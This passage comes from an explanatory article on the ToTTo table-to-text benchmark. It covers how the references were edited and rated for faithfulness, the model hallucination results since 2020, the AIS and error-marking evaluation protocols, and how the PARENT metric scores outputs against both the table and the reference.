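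To measure agreement on wording, the researchers calculated BLEU between different annotators' versions of the same sentence. It was 82.19 after deletion, 72.56 after pronoun replacement and 68.98 for the final sentences. Some similarity was inevitable because all three annotators started from the same text. But the original and final sentences scored only 43.17 against each other, so the annotators changed a lot and mostly made similar changes. They disagreed most often about verbs, such as whether a row of results supports "selected" or only "competed".

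Agreement doesn't guarantee that the highlighted cells are right. In *TraceBack*, Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026) checked 500 ToTTo examples by hand and found an error rate of 21.7% in the highlighted cells. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) also describes ToTTo's inputs as often faulty.

### What the model receives

The annotators started with a sentence and looked for the cells that supported it. The model has to work in the opposite direction, from the cells to a sentence. Formally, it learns a function

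f(T, M, H) = y

where T is the whole table, M is the page metadata, H is the set of highlighted cells and y is the final reference. T includes each cell's text, its position, the number of rows and columns it spans, and whether it is a header.

The highlighted cells specify what the model should write about, so omissions are easier to identify than in WikiBio, where the model has to choose the rows.

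In the development and test sets, the three annotators could highlight different cells and write different sentences. Parikh, Wang and colleagues give the model one of the three sets of cells, chosen at random, but use all three sentences as references. In roughly a quarter of the examples, at least one annotator highlighted different cells from the others, so a reference may contain a fact that the model was not told to mention.

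Although the task includes the whole table, the best baselines didn't use it. BERT-to-BERT, a network built from the pretrained language model BERT, scored 43.9 on BLEU when it received only the highlighted cells with their headers and the page metadata. It scored 26.8 when it received the full table with markers around the highlighted cells. Many tables were too large for the models of 2020 to handle well.

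With this shortcut, a model can reproduce some references only by guessing. One reference states that the 1956 Grand Prix motorcycle season had six races, which a reader can find by counting the table's rows. The model that saw only the highlighted cells wrote "eight". It couldn't see all the rows, so the mistake doesn't show that it would have miscounted them. But a faithful model would have left the number out.

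### Familiar and unfamiliar tables

A model could do well on ToTTo by learning how people usually describe a few common kinds of table. To test for this, Parikh, Wang and colleagues divided the test set by column and row headers. They first removed training examples whose set of headers was rare and also appeared in the development or test set. With h(d) for the set of headers in example d, they kept a training example if

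h(d) does not occur in the development or test set, or h(d) occurs more than 5 times in the original training set.

This removed about 11,000 of the 131,849 original training examples. It left the test set with an overlap half of 3,853 examples, whose header sets also occur in training, and a non-overlap half of 3,847, whose header sets do not. The researchers chose the threshold of 5 to make the halves similar in size. Each table in the non-overlap half has a new combination of headers, but it can still share individual headers, such as "Year", with training tables.

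Standard election tables, with columns for party, candidate and votes, probably fall mostly in the overlap half because the same headers appear in many articles. An unusual table of results from a local referendum is more likely to fall in the non-overlap half.

All the baselines did much worse on unfamiliar headers. BERT-to-BERT's BLEU score was 52.7 on the overlap half and about 35 on the non-overlap half.

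### How faithful were the references and the models?

Parikh, Wang and colleagues had people rate 500 outputs from each of the two best baselines, both versions of BERT-to-BERT. One was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and the other only on books because Wikipedia contains the unedited versions of the test sentences. Raters also judged one reference for each table as if a model had written it.

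| | Faithful, all | Faithful, overlap | Faithful, non-overlap | Highlighted cells covered | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 93.6% | 96.5% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| BERT-to-BERT (books) | 76.2% | 78.7% | 74.2% | 89.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT-to-BERT (books and Wikipedia) | 73.6% | 81.1% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

A sentence counted as unfaithful if it contained even one unsupported detail, and about a quarter of the models' sentences did. On WikiBio, models often became more faithful by including less, but ToTTo's references were both more faithful and more complete than the models' sentences. Raters judged about half of the models' sentences less informative than the references.

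The errors range from invented detail to reversed meaning. In a reference sentence about rugby's 1939 Currie Cup, Western Province lost to Transvaal 17–6, but the books-only model described Western Province as "winning 17–6". The model also wrote that "there were 512 microdrive models in 2000" from a table of Microdrives, small hard disks sold in 512-megabyte and 1-gigabyte versions.

The raters used a looser definition of "faithful" than the one used for Frank Lino's infobox. They accepted a detail if either the table or one of the references supported it. This could inflate the references' score in particular, because all three references for a table come from the same Wikipedia sentence. If all three annotators failed to delete the same unsupported phrase, raters could have accepted it in each reference because it also appeared in the others. The table alone may therefore support fewer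 than 93.6% of the references.

### What does this mean for the noisy-reference explanation?

Noisy training references can't fully explain why models hallucinate. If they did, a model trained on ToTTo should add unsupported details about as often as ToTTo's references do. Raters faulted 6.4% of the references but 23.8% and 26.4% of the models' sentences, about four times the rate. The conclusion holds even if the true figure for the references is somewhat higher than 6.4%.

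The comparison has two weaknesses. Raters judged references from the test set, and the training references could be noisier, although they went through the same editing steps. The models also received only the highlighted cells, so a reference that depended on the rest of the table was effectively divergent for them. A model trained on many references like the one about six Grand Prix races could learn to state totals it can't calculate from its input.

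The result also doesn't show that noise is unimportant. Rebuffel and colleagues' ordinary model, trained on ToTTo's unedited sentences, scored only 20.6%. The 2020 evaluation, which reported 76.2%, used a different model and different raters, so we can't attribute the whole difference to editing. A cleaner experiment would train one model on the original sentences and an identical one on the final sentences, and have the same people rate both. ToTTo has the data for this, because each example includes the sentence at every stage of editing, according to the dataset guide from GEM, a collection of text-generation benchmarks.

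A newer experiment changes how the model learns from the edited references. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, start from the observation that patterns a language model has learned from its training data can interfere with its faithfulness to the input. Ordinary training on ToTTo shows the model only the reference sentences, whereas their method also shows it unfaithful ones:

1. Train a language model on half of the ToTTo pairs in the ordinary way.
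2. For each table in the other half, generate a corrupted sentence. At each token, a random draw decides whether the trained model or the original pretrained model, which does not see the table, supplies the next one. The result is fluent but includes material that has nothing to do with the table.
3. Train the model further to prefer the reference to the corrupted sentence.

The loss in the last step is

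L = −log σ(β log [p(y) / p₀(y)] − β log [p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)])

where y is the reference and y⁻ the corrupted sentence. The probabilities p come from the model in training and p₀ from the model at the end of step 1, and both depend on the table. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β scales the two terms. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the reference, or lowers that of the corrupted sentence, relative to where each started.

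Corrupted sentences worked best when 40% to 60% of their tokens came from the model that can't see the table. If the share is too small, the corrupted sentence is nearly as good as the reference, and the model being trained learns to make both less likely and starts repeating itself. If it is too large, the corrupted sentence is so obviously wrong that the model learns little from rejecting it.

Five annotators compared outputs from two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 125 ToTTo tables. They judged the version trained with SCOPE more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the version with ordinary training more faithful in 15.2%, with the rest tied. Both versions had learned from the same edited references, so the difference comes from the training method. Making the model larger hardly helped with ordinary training, as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 46.4 and the 13-billion-parameter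 version 46.6 on an automatic measure that penalises both hallucination and omission. SCOPE raised these scores to 51.9 and 54.3.

Clean references remove one cause of hallucination, but a model can still rely on patterns from its pretraining instead of the table, and training it to imitate clean references doesn't fully prevent this.

### Why the references set a ceiling

A score of 76% is clearly below the references' 93.6%. The comparison would be much less informative for a model that scored 93% or 95%, because nobody knows why 6.4% of the references failed.

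If all of the rejected references really do contain unsupported details, a perfectly faithful model could score close to 100%, well above the references. But if the references were faithful and the raters rejected them because the tables were confusing, the raters would probably reject a perfect model's descriptions of the same tables too, and no model could score much above 94%. Someone would have to check the rejected references one at a time to find out which explanation is closer to the truth.

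Sampling error adds to the problem. With 500 rated outputs, a score near 94% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the evaluation couldn't reliably separate a model at 93% from one at 95%.

### Results since 2020

Automatic scores on ToTTo rose quickly at first. In *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, Kale and Rastogi (2020) trained T5 on ToTTo and reached 49.5 BLEU, up from 44.0 for the best original baseline. On the non-overlap half, the largest T5 model scored 41.4, a gain of more than six points. Even the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, beat BERT-to-BERT on the development set. Kale and Rastogi's human evaluation covered WebNLG but not ToTTo, so it doesn't show whether T5's higher ToTTo scores came with fewer hallucinations.

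ToTTo's leaderboard uses only automatic scores. The test references are private, so researchers submit their outputs through a form and receive BLEU, PARENT and BLEURT scores for the whole test set and for each half. BLEURT is a trained model's estimate of how well an output matches the reference. When GEM compiled its guide, an anonymous system ranked first with 49.2 on BLEU and 58.7 on PARENT, almost the same as T5's 49.5 and 58.4. Parikh, Wang and colleagues warn against treating the leaderboard as the definitive measure of performance.

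Two human evaluations from 2021 suggest that trained models were already close to the references. *Plan-then-Generate* (2021) tested a system that plans the order of the content before writing the sentence. On 200 examples, graders' ratings of its faithfulness did not differ significantly from their ratings of the references, but a small difference could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

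*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gives percentages. Raters first decided whether they could understand a sentence on its own. If they could, they judged whether the table and its description supported everything in it. They rated 200 outputs from each of five models, three sizes of T5 and two of ByT5, a version that reads text as individual bytes:

| | Understandable | Supported, if understandable |
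|---|---|---|
| References | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| T5-Small | 86.5% | 88.6% |
| T5-Base | 91.1% | 86.6% |
| T5-XL | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| ByT5-Base | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| ByT5-XL | 79.5% | 86.2% |

Only T5-XL scored significantly below the references on support, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of sentences that were both understandable and supported. T5-Base was about as good as the human-edited references on this measure, at about 79% compared with 76%, though raters had already set aside 5% of its outputs, mostly for garbled characters.

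The faithfulness figures of 76% and 88%, from a year apart, aren't directly comparable because the raters followed different instructions and no longer accepted a detail just because a reference contained it. The raters also judged the references and the models' outputs on different tables, since the test set's references are private and those from the development set were used instead. Still, the models scored only two to six points below the references, which leaves little room for better models to show progress on ToTTo.

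The most recent human ratings are much lower, for reasons mostly unrelated to progress. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, annotators judged 30 outputs from each of four models. They rated 47% of outputs as faithful for LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and 27% for the same model after further training on ToTTo. They rated none of the outputs from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two much older models, as faithful.

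The models in that study had a harder task than the 2020 models because the researchers kept only the highlighted cells in the input. One input gives the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn. The reference names Alma Jodorowsky as the actress, but her name isn't in the input. LLaDA named Maisie Williams, and the version with further training named Colin Hanks. A faithful sentence would have mentioned the film and the role without naming the actress.

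Leaving out the page title may also explain why further training seemed to make LLaDA worse. In Parikh, Wang and colleagues' sample, 82% of references depended on the page title. Without it, most of ToTTo's edited references become divergent, and training on them rewards a model for supplying a name it hasn't seen. After this training, the share of LLaDA's outputs with a wrong name or other entity rose from 23% to 40%. But with only 30 outputs per model, the changes could be due to chance.

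As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a human evaluation of a current frontier model's faithfulness on ToTTo. Duong and colleagues' raters compared two versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and gave preferences, which don't show how often either version was faithful. The diffusion study left out larger instruction-tuned systems so that other researchers could repeat its experiments on a single GPU.

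## How do people decide whether a table supports a sentence?

The human scores quoted so far come from raters who followed different rules. Some accepted a detail if a reference sentence contained it, some accepted ordinary background knowledge, and some accepted neither. Anyone planning such an evaluation has to decide how much a reader may infer from the table, and whether raters should give each sentence one verdict or mark every error in it.

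### How much may a reader infer?

Suppose that a Wikipedia article with the title "2018 Millbrook mayoral election" contains this invented table:

| Candidate | Party | Votes | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Ortiz | Democratic | 5,210 | 51.1 |
| Thomas Hale | Republican | 4,990 | 48.9 |

Under a strict rule, the table has to state a claim, either in the same words or in a close paraphrase. Under a rule of reasonable inference, a reader may also combine cells and use ordinary knowledge of how elections work. The two rules give these verdicts on four things a model might write about Ortiz:

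| Claim | Strict | Reasonable inference | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "won" | Unsupported | Supported | She has more votes, but no cell names a winner |
| "narrowly won" | Unsupported | Probably supported | The margin is 220 votes, but no cell says what counts as narrow |
| "was re-elected" | Unsupported | Unsupported | No cell shows who was mayor before |
| "became the first woman mayor" | Unsupported | Unsupported | "Maria" suggests a woman, but the table lists no earlier mayors |

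Most people would accept "won", because the candidate with more votes in a two-candidate race for mayor almost always takes office. The same inference can fail in other elections. *Error Analysis of ToTTo Table-to-Text Neural NLG Models* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2022) reproduces the results of Bulgaria's 1901 parliamentary election, in which the party with the third-most votes won the most seats.

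"Narrowly" is harder to settle because it has no exact meaning. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes a similar dispute over a basketball report. A sportswriter had called a team "desperate", and annotators marked the word as an error because the team had won half its games and still had 19 to play.

Adding one label to the table could change the verdict on "was re-elected". Wikipedia's election tables often put "(inc.)", for incumbent, after the name of the person who already holds the office. If the label followed Ortiz's name, a reader could reasonably infer that she was re-elected. If it followed Hale's, the table would contradict the claim, and the error would change from extrinsic to intrinsic.

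The choice of rule can greatly change a model's error rate. Suppose a model writes one sentence about each of 100 tables like this one and gets every name and number right. Of these sentences, 40 give only the vote totals, 30 add "won", 15 add "narrowly won", 10 add "was re-elected" and 5 add "became the first woman mayor". The model's error rate is 60% under the strict rule and 15% under reasonable inference. An evaluator who accepts "won" but rejects "narrowly" would report 30%.

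The choice of rule can also change which model looks better. Suppose a second model gives only the totals in 80 sentences and writes "was re-elected" in the other 20. Its error rate is 20% under both rules, so it looks much better than the first model under the strict rule and slightly worse under the reasonable-inference rule.

Allowing reasonable inference is the better rule for ToTTo because its annotators kept phrases that a reader could infer from the table. A strict rule would mark many of the dataset's own references as unsupported and penalise a model for inferring who won an election. But "reasonable" needs to be defined with examples, or annotators will interpret it differently.

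### One verdict for each sentence

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* introduced a protocol with the name Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). For a sentence s and a source P, the basic test is whether a typical reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to this statement:

According to P, s.

The definition doesn't specify a level of confidence, so it allows both strict and reasonable inference. The instructions to annotators give more guidance. Annotators first decide whether they can understand the sentence without seeing the table. They see the table, the highlighted cells and the page metadata only in the second step, when they judge support.

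One sentence in the instructions reads "J. Thomas Heflin (D) was a member until November 1, 1920" and then names his successor. It fails the first step because it doesn't say what Heflin was a member of. An annotator who could see the page title might fill in the institution without noticing it was missing. The researchers found they had to hide the source at this step to keep annotators strict.

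The instructions for the second step give examples of acceptable and unacceptable inferences. One caption calls Albanians the largest ethnic group in Gjilan, a town in Kosovo. No cell contains the word "largest", but the annotator should accept the caption because a reader can easily compare the population figures.

Another caption, about the 1825 election for Costa Rica's head of state, says that Juan Mora Fernández was the head of state and won 11 "seats" in San José, 8 in Cartago and so on. The table doesn't show what those numbers count, so the annotator should reject the caption. The explanation cites only "seats" as a problem, not the claim that Mora Fernández was head of state, even though a reader has to infer his victory from the numbers. Judging by these examples, an annotator would probably accept "Ortiz won".

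Annotators must ignore whether the table is correct, so AIS measures faithfulness, not factuality. Any part of the table can support a sentence, so a sentence can pass even if it leaves out every highlighted cell. For example, a model asked to describe Ortiz's result could describe Hale's instead and still get a full score. Evaluations that use AIS therefore also need a separate measure of omission.

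In the ToTTo study, five annotators judged each sentence, and the majority decided. Out of every 100 references, about 16 failed the first step because they didn't make sense away from their page, which is a different fault from hallucination. About 8 more failed the second step because the table didn't support them. Annotators never judged whether the table supported the first 16, so the references' support score of 91.0% leaves them out.

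Pairs of annotators agreed 95% of the time on whether a sentence was understandable and 92% of the time on whether the table supported it. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84 for the first question and 0.74 for the second. The correction is large because most answers were "yes". Two annotators who answered the second question at random, but said "yes" as often as the real ones did, would agree about 70% of the time.

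These values are far above the kappa of 0.30 for judgements of WikiBio's references, but the protocol may not be the only reason. The annotators were nine full-time employees. They first did a pilot in which they justified every answer in writing, and the researchers used their mistakes to rewrite the instructions. ToTTo's sentences also contain less unsupported material than WikiBio's, which leaves fewer doubtful cases.

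Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong. To check for this, two of the researchers themselves rated 50 news summaries and 50 answers to questions. The annotators agreed with one another more than with the researchers, who were stricter when a text was vague. The researchers didn't repeat this check for tables. Instead, a leader of the annotation team reviewed about a quarter of the 7,242 table judgements and approved 96% of those reviewed.

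### What a yes-or-no label loses

The label gives little information about how an output failed. In one of the study's examples, T5-base wrote that the baseball player Manny Trillo had "1,780 hits, and 1,562 stolen bases". Trillo played 1,780 games and had 1,562 hits, so the model had matched both numbers to the wrong columns.

ByT5-XL generated a sentence in which a candidate named Churchill won the 1877 New York state election with 371,798 votes, ahead of Tremain, Bostwick and Soule. The four ran for different offices on the same party's ticket, and Churchill seems to have lost. The sentence also gives Tremain more votes than Churchill, even though it places Churchill first.

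The first model's sentence misinterprets the column headers, and the second's is wrong about what kind of table it describes. Annotators label both sentences "no", as they would a sentence with one wrong digit. These labels are enough to estimate how many of a model's sentences are unfaithful, but a developer who wants to fix the model has to read the failures again.

### Marking each error

In 2020, Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter introduced a more detailed method for checking computer-written basketball reports of about 300 words. Annotators highlight each wrong word or phrase, assign it to a category and correct it if they can. Three people mark each report, and a curator keeps the errors that at least two of them found.

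The original method tests whether a report is true in the real world, so if the data record only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, a report may say that the game took place in Memphis, as long as it did. Thomson and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that good reports include likely inferences and that annotators who know the sport find real-world errors easier to spot. They also point out that a system may draw on so many sources that nobody can say exactly what its input was.

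Sundararajan and colleagues adapted the method to ToTTo's tables about politics and made it a closer test of faithfulness. In the basketball scheme, annotators marked a statement "not checkable" if they could not check it or if checking it would take too long. In the ToTTo scheme, the same category covers any detail missing from the input, even a true one. If public records showed that Ortiz was Millbrook's first woman mayor but the input did not, annotators would accept the claim under the basketball rules but mark it "not checkable" under the ToTTo rules.

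Their scheme has eight categories. The examples below come from their paper and from the annotation guide in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, a follow-up study from 2024:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word | A wrong verb, preposition, adjective or adverb | "Ling won", when Ling lost |
| Name | A wrong person, party or place | Urban Ahlin, instead of Tobias Billström, as deputy speaker of Sweden's parliament |
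| Date | A wrong day, month or year | A US senator who took office in 1922 instead of 1921 |
| Number | A wrong count of votes or seats, or a wrong percentage | A Bulgarian party that "won 58,860 of the 164 seats" (58,860 was its number of votes) |
| Context | A phrase that misleads the reader about the input | An election "for mayor of Florence Pendleton", who is a person |
| Not checkable | A detail that the input doesn't contain | The day and month of Algeria's 2007 election, when the input gives neither |
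| Non-English | Missing or garbled letters in a foreign name | "Pawe Gra" for Paweł Graś |
| Other | Simple grammar and punctuation mistakes, or nonsense | A party abbreviation that became "GSSSDULSVDHSS" |

The follow-up study replaced "not checkable" with "addition", which covers words or details that the input doesn't support or that stray from its topic. The study gives the Algerian date as its example.

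Annotators can often mark the same fault in more than one way. If a model wrote "Hale won with 5,210 votes", one annotator could mark one error, the name "Hale". Another could decide that the sentence is about Hale and mark two errors, "won" and "5,210". The basketball annotators were instructed to choose the marking with the fewest errors, but finding it can take some searching. In one sentence, one annotator marked seven errors and another marked nine because they disagreed about which player the sentence was about.

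### What went wrong in the politics tables?

Sundararajan and colleagues examined the outputs of four T5 models for the 754 politics tables in ToTTo's development set, a total of 3,016 sentences. They trained one model themselves and took the other three from the GEM benchmark.

| | Their T5-base | GEM T5-small | GEM T5-base | GEM T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error or omission | 46% | 47% | 49% | 51% |
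| Omission but no error | 32% | 29% | 32% | 31% |
| Problem with the input | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| At least one error | 16% | 18% | 14% | 13% |
| Errors marked | 139 | 162 | 124 | 103 |
| Wrong words among them | 63 | 74 | 49 | 47 |

The paper has another version, whose abstract covers seven models and 5,278 sentences and gives much the same results. More than 45% of each model's sentences were free of errors, and wrong words were the most common fault.

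Wrong words made up 44% of the 528 errors in the four-model version. Most were verbs, such as "won" for "lost", "defeated" for "succeeded" or "elected" for "contested". These verbs state the main point of a sentence about an election, and the model often has to work them out from the numbers because no cell contains them. Wrong names accounted for another 71 errors, wrong numbers for 39 and wrong dates for 36.

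Only ten errors, or 2%, were details that the input didn't contain. Models trained on WikiBio typically went wrong by adding a nationality or an occupation, whereas these models mostly misdescribed facts they had been given. ToTTo's editing may have taught them to add less. The subject matter may also play a part, since a model can easily confuse the winner and the loser in an election table, but can't make that mistake with an infobox about one person.

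The count of added details is probably too low, because Sundararajan and colleagues did not mark individual errors in sentences whose inputs had problems, such as a missing cell. A model may be more likely to add details when a cell is missing. If all those sentences contained errors, the proportion of faulty sentences would rise from 18% to 24% for T5-small and from 13% to 18% for T5-large.

The totals also weight all errors equally, so a missing letter in a name, which would mislead few readers, counts as much as naming the wrong winner. Garbled foreign names account for 80 of the 528 errors, and for more than a fifth of T5-large's, because T5's vocabulary lacks certain letters, such as the "ō" in the name of the Japanese prime minister Sanetomi Sanjō. Thomson and colleagues suggest asking annotators whether each error reduces their trust in the system, which would separate minor errors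 from serious ones.

AIS and error marking ranked two of these models in opposite orders. Among the sentences they could understand, AIS annotators judged 11.4% of T5-small's and 13.4% of T5-base's to be not fully supported. Error marking found faults in 18% of T5-small's sentences and 14% of those from GEM's T5-base. The AIS gap could be due to chance in a sample of 200, and the AIS sample covered all of ToTTo's topics, not just politics. Measuring how far the protocols themselves differ would require applying both to the same outputs.

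### Do annotators agree on the kind of error?

*Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* reports a test of agreement between annotators. Three annotators marked errors in the same 60 outputs from four models. The models had generated some of these outputs from input tables that the researchers had corrected. Fleiss' kappa for error category was 0.622, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement.

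The annotators usually marked the same words. They also nearly always agreed on whether an output contained an error at all, and the published table of their choices shows only one disagreement of that kind. What they disagreed about was the category:

| Category | Cases | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 31 | 17 |
| Context | 26 | 7 |
| Addition | 18 | 12 |
| No error | 16 | 15 |

A disagreement can appear in more than one row. The most common confusion was between word and context errors, with nine cases, followed by that between context errors and additions, with five or six.

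Context errors and additions are easy to confuse because many phrases fit both definitions. In the basketball reports, a context error was a true statement that misled the reader, such as the one that seemed to put Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team. By 2024, the category covered any phrase that "contradicts or makes unsupported assumptions about the given input data", while an addition was a detail "unsupported by the given context".

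Three annotators could find the same error in "Ortiz was re-elected" and label it differently. One could call it a context error because it assumes that Ortiz was already mayor. Another could call it an addition because the table has no information about her past. A third could mark "re-elected" as a wrong word and correct it to "elected".

The disagreement matters most for separating intrinsic from extrinsic errors. The 2024 study treats additions as extrinsic and nearly all its other categories as intrinsic, so "was re-elected" is extrinsic if an annotator calls it an addition and intrinsic if the annotator chooses either of the other labels. Since the table neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the error should be extrinsic. The number of faulty sentences in such a study is therefore much more reliable than the split between contradictions and additions. The researchers plan to simplify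 the two definitions. It might be better to ask annotators first whether any cell contradicts the phrase, because they can answer by pointing to the cell.

### What does each method cost?

Marking the errors in a single ToTTo sentence takes about as long as giving a verdict on it. Each annotator in the 2024 test needed about three hours for 60 outputs, or three minutes each. By the end of the AIS study, a table judgement took 194 seconds on average, down from 325 in the pilot, when annotators also had to write justifications. In both cases, annotators probably spent much of the time reading the table.

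The number of annotators makes a bigger difference. With five people per sentence, evaluating 200 outputs from one model with AIS takes about 54 hours of work. At three minutes per sentence, one person would need about 150 hours to mark the 3,016 politics sentences, and three people each marking all of them would need about 450 hours in total. Longer texts cost more to mark, and Thomson and colleagues paid about $30 for three annotators to check one 300-word basketball report.

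Using only one annotator saves money but misses errors. When Thomson and colleagues compared each annotator's work with a verified list of errors in 90 basketball reports, each had found 82% to 87% of the errors, and any two together had found at least 95%. One researcher marked nearly all the outputs in the 2024 ToTTo study, so its error counts may be somewhat low, although an error is easier to spot in one sentence than in a full report.

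Error marking also takes more work than AIS. The basketball annotators had to pass a test on a report that the researchers had already marked, and a curator had to reconcile their annotations when they marked the same error differently. AIS annotators need training too, but a majority vote settles each verdict without a curator.

Annotators can save time by answering the yes-or-no question for every sentence and marking errors only in the sentences that fail. In the AIS study, between 18 and 25 of each model's 200 outputs were understandable but not fully supported. Three annotators could mark the errors in that many outputs in under four hours of combined work, and the evaluator would learn how often the model makes errors and what kinds it tends to make.

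## What does scoring against the table catch that scoring against a reference misses?

Human evaluation costs too much to repeat after every small change to a model, so developers mostly compare versions with automatic scores. Dhingra and colleagues use a WikiBio infobox to show how a score based only on the reference can go wrong. The infobox describes Michael Dahlquist:

| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
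| Birth name | Michael Dahlquist |
| Born | December 22, 1965, Seattle, Washington |
| Died | July 14, 2005 (aged 39), Skokie, Illinois |
| Genres | Male |
| Occupation(s) | Drummer |
| Instruments | Drums |

The "Genres" row is evidently a mistake in the data. The reference sentence gives Dahlquist's dates and calls him "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", although no row mentions Silkworm. Dhingra and colleagues wrote three alternatives that all give his name and dates, continue with "was a" and differ only in how they end:

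| Ending | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "drummer" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU gives its highest score to the sentence with the wrong band, which shares phrases such as "drummer in the" with the reference. The sentence with the drummer's birthplace scores lower, even though the infobox supports it, because the reference doesn't contain "from Seattle, Washington". ROUGE, another measure of overlap with the reference, ranks the birthplace sentence last. PARENT, the score Dhingra and colleagues propose, uses the infobox as well as the reference and ranks the three sentences correctly.

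### How PARENT works

PARENT stands for "precision and recall of entailed n-grams from the table", where an n-gram is a sequence of n words. Precision measures how much of the output is supported, and recall measures how much of the relevant information the output includes.

Both depend on an estimate of whether the table supports a given word sequence g. The simplest estimate is word overlap:

w(g) = (number of words in g that occur anywhere in the table) / n

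The table's words include its attribute names and values. For Dahlquist's infobox, w("drummer from Seattle") is 2/3 because the table lacks only "from". Dhingra and colleagues also tried a co-occurrence estimate, which uses the training pairs to learn which words tend to appear in a reference when a given word appears in its table. With that estimate, "American" could get some support from "Seattle".

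To calculate precision, a program goes through every sequence of n words in the output. A sequence gets full credit if it occurs in the reference, and otherwise gets w(g):

Pₙ = average over the output's sequences of [1 if g is in the reference, otherwise w(g)]

If the output repeats a sequence more often than the reference does, the extra copies get only w(g). The program does this for sequences of one to four words and takes the geometric mean:

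P = (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

This gives full credit even to a word like "Silkworm", which the infobox doesn't support. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" unless the table contains it. That was reasonable for their models, which learned only from WikiBio, but a model pretrained on Dahlquist's Wikipedia article might well produce the word anyway.

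Recall has two parts. The recall against the reference gives each reference sequence a weight of w(g), so that an output loses nothing for leaving out "Silkworm":

Rₙ = (sum of w(g) over reference sequences that the output contains) / (sum of w(g) over all reference sequences)

The program again takes the geometric mean over the four lengths, which gives R(reference). For the recall against the table, it finds what fraction of each value's words appear in the output in the same order, and averages over all K rows:

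R(table) = (1/K) × Σ (words of the value found in order / words in the value)

Every row has the same weight here, so the score of a sentence about Dahlquist drops as much for omitting the mistaken genre as for omitting his occupation.

A number λ between 0 and 1 controls the balance between the two recalls, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

R = R(reference)^(1−λ) × R(table)^λ

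PARENT = 2PR / (P + R)

If human ratings are available, an evaluator can choose the λ whose scores agree with them best. Without ratings, Dhingra and colleagues set 1 − λ to the reference's own recall against the table, so a reference counts for more when it covers more of the table. On WikiBio this gives an average λ of 0.6. The program replaces any component that is zero with 0.00001, since a single zero would make the whole product zero. When a table has several references, the program keeps the highest score. A model's overall score is the average over all the test tables.

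### A case worked by hand

Suppose that Dahlquist's infobox had only five rows: name, Michael Dahlquist; birthplace, Seattle; deathplace, Skokie; occupation, drummer; instrument, drums. The reference is "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in Silkworm". One model writes "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle", and another writes "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in Nirvana", which is false. With single words only, the calculation is:

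| | "from Seattle" | "in Nirvana" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words found in the reference | 5/7 = 0.71 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Precision (P₁) | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Recall against the reference | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Recall against the table | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Combined recall, with λ = 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Final score | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The first row shows why a score based on the reference alone is higher for "in Nirvana". PARENT's precision gives "Seattle" full credit because it is in the infobox, so the two sentences have equal precision. Only three words of the reference, "Michael", "Dahlquist" and "drummer", are in the infobox, and both sentences contain all three. The reference covers two of the infobox's five rows, so 1 − λ is 0.4.

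With sequences of all four lengths, "from Seattle" still scores higher than "in Nirvana", 0.72 compared with 0.67, but only because it covers another row of the table. The false sentence now has the higher precision, 0.84 compared with 0.79, because "drummer in" matches the reference and "drummer from" doesn't. A sentence that stopped at "drummer" would score 0.68, hardly more than the one that adds a false band. So PARENT can rank sentences correctly without detecting the hallucination.

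### Does PARENT agree with people?

Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT against 8,800 choices crowdworkers made between pairs of sentences for 1,100 infoboxes. The sentences came from 16 models: a template system, two simple neural networks and 13 versions of a pointer-generator network with different settings. They compared one model from each of the four families and, separately, the 13 versions with one another. The second comparison is harder because the versions are similar, but it is closer to what developers do when they tune a model.

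For each group, they calculated the correlation between the models' automatic scores and the workers' preferences. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means workers tended to prefer models with lower scores.

| Score | Four families | 13 versions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
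| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU with the table's values as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| PARENT with co-occurrence | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| PARENT with word overlap | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

ROUGE's average of about zero combines two opposite results. ROUGE was moderately useful for telling a template system from a neural one, but a developer who used it to tune the pointer-generator would probably have chosen one of the worse versions.

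Both uses of the table were necessary. Removing w(g) from the precision and the reference recall lowered PARENT's average correlation from 0.838 to 0.168. Removing the recall against the table instead lowered it to 0.328. Both correlations were lower than plain BLEU's.

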